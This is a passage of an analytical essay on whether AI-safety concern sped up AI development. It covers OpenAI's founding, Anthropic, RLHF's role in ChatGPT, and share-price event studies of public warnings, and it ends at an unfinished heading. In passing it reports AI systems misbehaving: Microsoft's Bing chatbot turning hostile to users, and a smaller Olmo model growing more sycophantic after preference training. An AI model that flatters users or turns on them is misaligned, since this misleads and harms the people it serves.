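The best evidence about OpenAI is an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Two hours later Musk replied that this was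 "probably worth a conversation".

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The project would aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, would govern it. Altman also wanted to release a letter about regulation once the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Someone who saw AI purely as a business would probably not open an email by asking whether anybody could stop it. The email is close to conclusive evidence that the warnings had influence, though perhaps not that they influenced Altman. He was writing to Musk, who had already warned about AI in public, and he may have chosen an opening that would appeal to him. Tim Wu, reviewing Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, describes him as "leveraging Musk's paranoia into enormous sums of money". Even on this cynical reading, the warnings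 mattered because they had made Musk willing to pay. Altman's sincerity matters more to how we judge him than to whether the warnings had an effect.

Neither of Altman's emails mentions Yudkowsky. Almost eight years later, in a February 2023 tweet, Altman said that Yudkowsky had been "critical" to starting OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. By then Altman ran the best-known AI company and Yudkowsky was one of its fiercest critics, so the remark could both embarrass a critic and make Altman's company sound important. Altman's reliability as a witness is also disputed. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that when he testified in 2026, Musk's lawyers attacked his honesty with evidence from several former colleagues.

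The tweet is therefore weak, "straw in the wind" evidence. If Yudkowsky was critical to the decision, we would expect to find messages from 2015 in which Altman or Musk discussed his arguments. These two emails don't mention them, but that counts only slightly against the claim, since people seldom list their intellectual influences when proposing a project. Hagey's account suggests a less direct influence, in which conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI. Yudkowsky would then have mattered mainly because he had helped DeepMind find Thiel.

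### Fear of Google

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and others in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, he traced OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* quotes him as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" According to Musk, Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans as long as the AI survived.

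Musk had an interest in presenting OpenAI as a safety charity, because his case was that Altman had betrayed one. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had the opposite interest and told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). The two sides disagreed about Musk's motives but agreed that Google was central to them, which makes Google's role more believable than claims only one side made. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. The verdict concerned Musk's legal claims and is weak evidence about what started the race.

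The emails support both sides' accounts of Google. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". When he left in 2018, he complained in an email shown in court that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

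We can try to separate fear from rivalry by checking whether a founder was willing to share control of OpenAI, as someone who feared that one person would control AI should have been. A founder who mainly wanted to win should have sought control for himself. The plan of November 2015 fits fear better, since it required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. By autumn 2017, however, Musk was demanding majority ownership, absolute control and the job of chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published this account while he was suing it. A mixture of the two motives fits the record better than either alone.

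The researchers' pay is also useful evidence. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research leader, testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. OpenAI initially offered its founding team $175,000 each plus some stock, and added $100,000 the day after the launch. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Greed doesn't explain these choices. But the mission that attracted people also included openness and keeping AI out of the hands of a few companies, and Sutskever liked the respect OpenAI gave engineers. Accepting lower pay is evidence that they believed in the project, but not that they joined because of safety.

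Some people who worried about AI objected to OpenAI immediately. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, unnamed in the published version, warned Musk that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. The writer cited an essay by Scott Alexander on whether AI should be open. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. So the founders shared these critics' fear but rejected some of their advice. A critic can still blame that fear for OpenAI's founding, but can't fairly say that safety advocates as a group recommended it.

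DeepMind's own precautions may also have helped its rival, OpenAI. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard DeepMind's plans. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had used this information to double-cross him. The meeting could have given Musk the idea for OpenAI only if it took place before he agreed to Altman's outline on 24 June 2015; a later meeting could only have helped him carry out a plan he already had.

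### Open Philanthropy's grant

In 2017 Karnofsky's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and he joined the company's board. OpenAI had launched more than a year earlier, so the grant can't have caused its founding, though it could have helped the company grow.

OpenAI was short of money, as we would expect if the grant mattered. In July 2017 Sutskever asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which he estimated would cost up to $18 million over the following year. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered more than half of that. Savitt told the jury that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during the dispute over control, which would have made other donations more valuable. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the grant was probably important for about two years at most. To find out whether OpenAI could have managed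 without the grant, we would need the company's budgets and records of its discussions with other donors.

Open Philanthropy said it made the grant mainly to gain influence. Its critics reply that the grant also worked as an endorsement and encouraged people who cared about safety to take jobs at OpenAI, where many of them made its systems more capable. If so, some of those who joined after the grant should mention it as a reason. The grant cannot explain the most important case, Amodei, because he joined before it, in 2016. Karnofsky has since defended the grant, arguing that without OpenAI a similar company that cared less about the risks would probably have taken its place. That may be true, but it is the grant-maker's own judgement of what would have happened.

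### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted to put safety first. Ordinary ambition could also explain why people who had led the work on GPT-3, then the most impressive language model, wanted their own company.

By November 2022 Anthropic had built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT but had not released it. By waiting, the company gave up a large commercial advantage, which is hard to explain if its founders' talk of safety was only marketing. It is easier to explain if they were both ambitious and worried about safety.

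Anthropic's early money came largely from people with the same worry. Tallinn led the first round. In 2022 the company raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, and others close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Google and Amazon committed billions in 2023, but that is weak evidence that other investors would have replaced these funders in 2021, because ChatGPT had since changed how investors saw the industry. Still, Anthropic's founders could probably have raised a smaller sum elsewhere, since they had a record of building large models, whereas Hassabis had been trying to sell an idea.

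Of the three companies, Anthropic was most clearly founded because of safety concerns, since its founders already had well-paid jobs at a leading AI company. But this also means they were already working in the industry, and they would presumably have kept building larger models at OpenAI if they had stayed. Founding Anthropic sped up AI only if the two companies together moved faster than OpenAI would have with the founders still on its staff.

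One incident suggests that competition did lead to earlier releases. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If this is right, Anthropic's existence brought forward one of the most important product launches in AI, even though Anthropic was holding back its own chatbot. OpenAI's internal messages from November 2022 could show when it would otherwise have launched ChatGPT.

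### Would others have done it anyway?

The main alternative to all these stories is that better chips and methods made powerful AI possible, and somebody was bound to build it. Sutskever gave a similar explanation in July 2017, when he wrote that the simplest early ideas about neural networks had been "right all along, and we needed modern hardware to get them working". He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics chips.

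Hardware and technical knowledge were not enough to make Google the first to build a very large language model. It had more than 100 times as many chips as OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which such models rely, but OpenAI took the lead with GPT-3 in 2020. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, proposed combining the company's computing power to train one giant model, but that Google's leaders did not accept this until ChatGPT alarmed them. This evidence from inside the company most likely to have replaced OpenAI shows that Google was not about to build such a model immediately.

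It also shows that somebody at Google wanted to, though he could already point to GPT-3 as an example. Legg makes a similar point about DeepMind. "Maybe we've sped things up a bit," he told Patel, but he thinks many of the advances "would have happened before too long anyway", because researchers often arrive at the same idea at about the same time. As a co-founder of DeepMind, he has an obvious reason to hope this is true. The evidence makes a delay of a year or more without OpenAI quite plausible, but it is much less plausible that there would have been no race at all.

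People in AI safety often give more exact figures, for example that Anthropic shortened the time to AGI by a few months. Similar guesses about safety-minded employees at OpenAI range from six months to three years. These figures are usually impressions with no calculation behind them, and the result depends heavily on the speedup assumed. If competition from Anthropic made the rest of the industry work 10% faster for three years, the industry would do 39.6 months' work in 36 months, a gain of 3.6 months. A 3% speedup would gain about one month, and a 30% speedup almost eleven. Nobody has measured the speedup, and it could even be negative if splitting up a strong team slowed both halves down.

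To make a serious estimate, a researcher would pick a milestone, such as the first model to reach a certain score on a fixed test. They would then work out which company would have reached it next, using that company's budgets and training plans and allowing for the work that Anthropic's staff would have done elsewhere. The result would still be better reported as a range than as a single number.

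### Is the world more dangerous as a result?

Even if safety-minded founders brought AI forward by two years, they may still have made it safer by changing who built it and how. Legg argues that DeepMind, which he calls the first AGI company, always had an AGI safety group and gave the subject some credibility by publishing papers on it. When he tried to hire for this work around 2013, his first recruit would take the job only part-time, for fear of damaging his career. The likely alternative developers were not reassuring. Hassabis turned down Facebook's offer for DeepMind because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

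If the founders improved the field in this way, their companies should do more safety work than comparable companies with other founders. Finding such a difference would help, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because researchers who care about safety choose employers who share their concern. Some of the difference may come from people who would have done similar work elsewhere.

Hassabis had hoped to bring the best researchers together in a single team that could take its time. OpenAI's founding ended that hope, and Mallaby writes that once consumers embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." It is doubtful that the single team would have lasted even without OpenAI, because Facebook was already competing for researchers and DeepMind's leaders were struggling to get Google to agree to an independent ethics and safety board.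 Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, but his LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, pointing out that hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons.

Some defenders of the founders imagine a history in which nobody worried about AI and none of the three companies existed. Language models arrive several years later than they did, as dull office software. Few people study the risks, because nobody talks about general intelligence. Chips keep getting cheaper, so when a large company notices that bigger models work better, it can build enormous ones very quickly. Powerful AI comes later in this scenario, but it improves faster and surprises everyone.

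This is partly believable, because neural networks did improve rapidly once researchers had chips fast enough for a decades-old idea. But much of the recent investment in AI chips came from companies that were already building large models. With less interest in AI, chip-makers would have had less reason to improve those chips, and the sudden jump might have been smaller. The storyteller also chooses when a company notices that bigger models work better. If that happens in 2027, safety researchers have lost a decade of work on the problem, but by 2045 they may have had time to start the field for other reasons.

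## Human-feedback training and the success of ChatGPT

Critics also blame safety researchers for developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Christiano and others on OpenAI's safety team published the first recognisably modern version of the method because they wanted AI systems to do what people ask. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety now think RLHF made language models good enough to sell, and so intensified the race they had hoped to avoid.

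### How RLHF works and why safety researchers developed it

A language model that has only learned to imitate text from the internet is awkward to use. If someone types a question, it may produce more questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised training.
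2. The model produces several answers to each request and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. The first model generates new answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly. A penalty usually stops it from drifting too far from an earlier version.

The dispute about ChatGPT is largely over how much the second and third steps add to the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says they help partly because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

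Christiano explained his motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post from January 2023. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected this to cause problems eventually, since people can't reliably judge everything a very capable system does. But most researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in the deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start improving it.

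RLHF also had obvious commercial uses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, which companies want whether or not they fear a catastrophe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls it the core of ChatGPT's success. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said they use or have used it. This is good evidence that RLHF is useful, but it doesn't show how much worse the next best method would have been.

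### From $10 billion to a few weeks

In a reply to Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that ChatGPT had probably done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of this effect, and later put its share at half or more.

Christiano called the figure "totally unreasonable", but he had been thinking mainly of investment in OpenAI. Habryka meant the whole industry, including what Google and Microsoft spend internally, and guessed that the total for 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 5% of the low end of that range and 2% of the high end, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. Another participant thought Habryka's estimate was inflated. If the total were $150 billion, $10 billion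 would be almost 7% of it.

They then had to convert money into time. If progress rose in proportion to spending, spending an extra 2 to 5% for one year would save 1 to 2.5 weeks. Each extra dollar usually buys less progress than the last, and Christiano put the gain at less than a week if the increase lasted one year, or 1 to 2 weeks if it was more general. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

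Most of the gap comes from two assumptions. Habryka thought that the money ChatGPT attracted would be aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and would therefore speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. Neither man tried to quantify this possibility, but a 10% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year, for example, would add about five weeks, for a total of 8 to 15. It would then account for between a third and two-thirds of Habryka's estimate.

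Both estimates are about releasing ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one part of ChatGPT. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's estimate for RLHF alone is 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He also guessed that it had sped up progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent. Christiano's two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but they don't confirm each other because both come from his intuition.

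Christiano also thought it made more sense to ask how much spending ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, since companies might have spent the same money later anyway.

None of these figures measures danger. Habryka was more worried that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors, especially Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading AI companies. He also worried that their involvement would make regulation harder. Another participant replied that very large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Christiano thought that drawing people's attention to AI a week earlier might even have been good. A critic who wants to show that RLHF backfired has to establish that these effects increased danger, as well as the number of weeks.

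### Can the effects add up to more than the total?

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion figure because other factors affected investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer and decisions by Google's leaders. If each of them got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he argued, their combined effects would far exceed the variation in investment that they were supposed to explain.

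Another participant answered with the example of two co-founders who wouldn't have started their company without each other. Their effects add up to 200%, as with the two essential investors earlier, so a total above 100% doesn't prove anyone wrong.

Christiano then corrected his own objection. The variances of independent causes add up, but their standard deviations do not. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically is from its average. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and 100 independent causes each push it up or down by $10 billion. If they all pushed the same way, they would move it by $1,000 billion, but most of the pushes cancel out. In billions of dollars, each cause has a variance of 10², or 100, so together they have a variance of 10,000, which gives a standard deviation of 100. A hundred different causes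 can therefore each have had a $10 billion effect, even though investment typically varies by only $100 billion.

Habryka agreed that he had been doing the sums "a bit wrong" too. He had assumed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that products such as ChatGPT account for half of this, or $50 billion to $125 billion. Ten billion is 20% of the lower figure and 8% of the higher. But if products account for half of the variance, their standard deviation is about 71% of the total, or $71 billion to $177 billion. A swing of $10 billion either way would explain at most 2% of the variance due to products.

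The correction makes Habryka's estimate seem much less excessive, but it is not evidence that $10 billion is right. It also works only for independent causes, and ChatGPT could hardly have existed without OpenAI.

### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF?

Habryka wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. This is wrong because OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a stronger model that finished its initial training in early 2022. A better comparison is between two earlier versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated most highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning on a reward model.

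Christiano thought the difference between 002 and 003 was real but modest. A developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, and said the big improvement had come with 002. Another user found 002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. These are only impressions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Human ratings also helped produce 002, so comparing it with 003 shows what reinforcement learning added, but not everything human feedback contributed.

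John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that a single round of supervised training on human-written answers would not have been enough on its own. He thought a developer "could have gotten pretty close" with several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, though it would have taken real work. This supports Christiano's view that there was a substitute for human-feedback training, but the substitute was harder to build than his phrase "nearly as well" might suggest.

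Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for its hostility to users. He took it as an example of a product without RLHF and considered it commercially unviable, but he was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since the chatbot kept repeating itself in a way that 002 did not. Bad behaviour is also weak evidence that a company skipped RLHF. Schulman told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though OpenAI had used its full instruction-following process, including reinforcement learning.

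Habryka had a stronger argument about other teams. He said that Anthropic was the only other company focused on making AI more capable that had its own RLHF process, and he discounted it because many of the same people worked there. Christiano answered that Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good" without the safety team. Schulman's account is less clear-cut. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the safety team's papers came first, and that he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 was finished. The safety team evidently influenced how he worked, but he was already an expert in reinforcement learning and might have reached something similar a year or two later. Habryka also complained that some defenders of RLHF had called their work hard to replace while denying that it mattered commercially.

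Chatbots were not new, since Google had already built Meena and LaMDA. Altman has said that the model behind ChatGPT was available to outside developers for about ten months, and that OpenAI kept waiting for one of them to build a good chatbot. Nobody did, which suggests that RLHF was not the only obstacle. But OpenAI had long forbidden many uses of chatbots, which weakens this evidence.

Christiano thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was designed for conversation, far more people could easily try it, and few of them had realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Schulman also stressed ease of use to Manke and said ChatGPT may have made up slightly fewer things than earlier models. OpenAI's staff did not expect a breakthrough. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested it liked it but were not very enthusiastic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account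 of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT reached a million in five days.

However, the interface and the training are hard to separate. Schulman told Patel that raters found it much easier to judge a conversation because they already had an idea how a helpful robot should behave. The chat format therefore made human feedback work better, and the feedback made the chat more pleasant to use. If people would have ignored either one without the other, both deserve full credit for the success, as with the two co-founders.

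### What newer models show

When researchers publish a model's scores after each stage of training, readers can measure what training on preferences adds. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two sizes of an open model before and after training it to favour better answers over worse ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports scores before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on a reward model.

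| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, larger version | Chat | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| Olmo, smaller version | Chat | 21.8 | 43.3 |
| Olmo, larger version | Following exact instructions | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| Rufus-Air | Difficult open-ended requests | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Rufus-Air | Creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| Rufus-Air | Following exact instructions | 80.0 | 80.7 |

The preference stages made the models' conversation and writing much more appealing but hardly changed how well they followed exact instructions. Chat scores rose by more than 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, at least if the aim is to please users. Olmo also improved at mathematics, and the larger version's score on one test rose from 74.4 to 86.6.

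Some of these gains may come from more training. *RLSR* (2025) controls for this better by using the same examples in two ways. A model trained to imitate the examples won 21.0% of its comparisons on a chat test, compared with 26.3% when the examples were used to score the model's own attempts. Doing both in turn raised this to 30.7%. The reward came from existing answers, so this is evidence about reinforcement learning, not about human preferences.

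Reinforcement learning helps even though a reward model can't contain more information than the data it learned from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) finds most support for the explanation that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one, so the reward model learns the easier task and then narrows the search for good answers.

These newer results are an imperfect guide to 2022 because AI models, not people, judged the chat tests. Olmo's preferences also came from AI judges and from a rule that favoured a large model's answers over a small one's. Flattery may also explain some of the appeal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the smaller Olmo model became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically after its preference stage.

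On the other hand, the newer results may understate what RLHF added in 2022. Ettinger and colleagues used answers from GPT-4.1 in their supervised training. OpenAI had almost certainly trained GPT-4.1 on human preferences, so some of the benefit of RLHF was probably already in the "before" scores. When OpenAI was building ChatGPT, it had no such model whose answers it could use.

Another participant in the 2023 exchange suspected that RLHF's commercial value came mainly from preventing bad answers. Olmo's scores don't support this. After the preference stage, the larger version's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, and the smaller version's rose only from 89.5 to 89.9. But both versions had already learned from thousands of safety examples, and standard tests may miss the tricks that determined users try on a famous chatbot.

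### What could still be measured

If OpenAI has kept the original GPT-3.5, it could still find out how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. It could train one copy with RLHF and another with several rounds of supervised training, using the same number of hours of human work on each. It could offer both models through a chat window and through the older text box, randomly assign volunteers to the four combinations, and count how many in each group came back a week later. A separate team could try to provoke embarrassing answers from both models. People who have used today's chatbots would be harder to impress than the public was in 2022, but the differences between the four groups would still be informative.

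The $10 billion could also be checked against Google's and Microsoft's budgets. Those from autumn 2022 would show how much the companies already planned to spend on AI, and later versions would show how much they added after ChatGPT and the reasons they gave.

It is much harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano thought GPT-4 would probably have surprised the public just as much. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's initial training by August 2022 and released the model 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT brought the surprise forward by less than four months. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so we can learn little from its release about a world without the method.

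Christiano attributed much of the disagreement to temperament, saying that he tends to think "fundamentals matter more" while Habryka sees events as "more contingent and random". Historians could test these attitudes on other technologies by measuring how soon after a surprise success a rival usually releases something similar. If the usual gap is a few months, we should start closer to Christiano's estimate, and if it is several years, closer to Habryka's. Even with a long historical record, ChatGPT could be an exception, and Habryka's estimate relies partly on the small chance that it was.

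## Public warnings about AI and investment in it

Frightening warnings about AI might draw billions of dollars into the field, as a chatbot can. Critics argue that when a respected scientist warns that AI could wipe out humanity, people overlook the advice to be careful and notice only the claim that AI is extremely powerful. In their view, investors then want shares in it, founders want to build it, students want to work on it, and governments want to get it before their rivals do.

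Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes an academic version of this argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper argues that AGI's promoters make promises about a future too distant for anyone to check yet, and that uncertainty about that future, including whether humanity will survive it, keeps investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. It interprets statements by AI leaders but doesn't examine whether any investor acted on them, so it proposes a mechanism without testing it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* provides an example of warnings and investment occurring together. By 2024, Amodei had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic while putting the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. But his investors may have liked Anthropic's models and ignored his forecast.

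A warning also gives people reasons to stay away from AI, such as the prospect of strict regulation. To find out whether it attracts more money and talent than it drives off, we need a separate measure for each group:

| Group | What should increase if the critics are right |
|---|---|
| Investors | Money raised by AI companies, and the prices of AI-related shares |
| Founders | The number of new companies building general-purpose AI |
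| Students | Applications for AI courses and jobs |
| Governments | Public spending on AI development |
| Everyone else | Online searches for AI products, and the stated belief that AI is powerful |

Some signs of interest in AI after a public warning are easy to misread. People who search for AI may be looking for a way to stop it, and a student who applies to an AI company may want to work on safety.

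### How an event study works

Share prices are the easiest measure to connect to a date, because they can react to news within minutes, while a private funding round may take months to negotiate. An event study tests whether a price moved unusually around the date of an event. For each day, researchers subtract the return they would have expected from the return that occurred:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

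Here *a* is the share's usual daily drift and *b* is how strongly it moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from ordinary days before the event. They then add up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days. If a share has no drift and usually moves twice as much as the market, its abnormal return is 3% on a day when the market rises 1% and the share rises 5%.

AI share prices vary so much that the effect of a warning is hard to detect. Suppose a share's abnormal return typically varies by 3% a day. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so the typical variation over three days is 3% × √3, or 5.2%. At the conventional 5% significance threshold, a three-day move counts as unusual only if it is at least 1.96 times that, or about 10%. A warning that really moved the price by 10% would be detected only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect would have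 to be almost 15%.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was worth about $5 trillion in September 2026. If a warning had added $10 billion to its value, the figure Habryka and Christiano argued over for ChatGPT, its share price would have risen by 0.2%, and nobody could have detected the warning's effect.

Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging many events. With 25 unrelated warnings, the 10% threshold falls to about 2%. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) applied this approach to 47 AI model releases, measuring US government bond yields for 15 trading days on either side of each. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release of a closed model, which only its owner can run and modify. They rose by about the same amount around releases of models that anyone can download. Björkegren found almost no effect when pooling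 the two kinds. An average over all AI warnings could also mislead if, for example, warnings from outsiders attracted investors while warnings from company heads deterred them.

Björkegren's results also depend on release dates being unrelated to other news that affects bonds. The equivalent assumption is harder to believe for warnings, because people tend to issue them just after AI has done something impressive, which would attract investors anyway.

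### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

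Here is a rough event study of Nvidia's shares, using closing prices, the S&P 500 index as the market, and the assumption that Nvidia has no drift and moves twice as much as the index:

| Three-day window | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Predicted for Nvidia | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, from its official date (22–24 March) | +2.2% | −0.8% | −1.6% | +3.8% |
| Letter, from the main news coverage (29–31 March) | +5.1% | +3.4% | +6.8% | −1.7% |
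| Extinction statement (30 May–1 June) | +2.4% | +0.4% | +0.8% | +1.6% |

None of the results comes close to 10%. The letter seems to have helped Nvidia if we measure from the letter's official date, but hurt it if we measure from a week later, when most newspapers covered the letter. The first window also overlaps with Nvidia's developer conference, where the company promoted its new AI products.

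A longer window would capture slower reactions from investors, but also more unrelated news. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter. The letter was largely a response to GPT-4, so the release could have caused both the warning and a rush to buy chips. The problem is worse for the extinction statement, because on 24 May Nvidia forecast quarterly sales more than 50% above what analysts expected, and its shares rose 24% the next day. Anyone who started the window four trading days before the statement, to allow for leaks, would attribute Nvidia's biggest jump that year to the statement.

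Counting new companies has similar pitfalls. Elon Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months after signing the letter, but he had incorporated it on 9 March, before the letter came out. The letter therefore can't have given him the idea, though earlier warnings may have.

### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings of 2026 reached many more people. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human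 extinction within ten years at over 10%.

That Saturday, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. Altman and Musk agreed with him. The same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026.

Most AI shares fell when markets opened on Monday, whereas they should have risen if warnings work mainly as advertisements for AI. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4% and the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq index lost only 0.5%. If Nvidia moves twice as much as the Nasdaq, its abnormal return was −2.3%, well short of the 5.9% that a one-day test requires. The fall across the whole chip industry is harder to dismiss. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg,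 2026) reports that an index of semiconductor shares was down almost 6% that morning.

Investors had other worries that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Expensive oil and higher interest rates should have hurt most technology companies, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all rose 1.4% to 2% in the morning. The analyst Gil Luria explained the split to Roytburg by saying that if AI development slows, companies that own data centres can stop building new ones and collect the profits from those they have, while chipmakers lose orders. This fits the pattern much better than oil or interest rates do, so the calls for a slowdown probably did move prices.

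However, investors may have been reacting to the companies' spending plans and very little to the danger. Chipmakers' biggest customers had just said they wanted to go more slowly. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, interpreted the calls for restraint in commercial terms. Any business's shares would fall if its main customers talked about slowing down, even without a warning about extinction.

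Coxon's resignation is a better test, because he announced a danger without changing any company's plans. Judging by figures from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), Nvidia's shares fell about 5% between 4 September and the close on 11 September, the last trading day before Amodei's essay. The fall is also evidence against the advertising theory, but weak evidence, because a four-day move would have to be almost 12% to count as unusual. Some investors may also just have been taking profits, since the shares had gained 8.7% on 27 August after an optimistic forecast.

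Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company and one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% on the Monday, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Amodei's essay may have contributed, but so may the news that SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its OpenAI shares on a stock exchange. Both stories broke on the same Saturday, so an event study can't separate their effects.

The warnings didn't obviously make governments want more AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Huamani reports. President Trump played down the danger and said America must stay ahead, according to a second ifeng report (2026). Sanders had already called for AI regulation and Trump had long wanted America to lead, so neither reaction shows that the warnings changed either man's mind. Changes to draft budgets in the following months would be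 better evidence.

### Why neither a rise nor a fall would settle the matter

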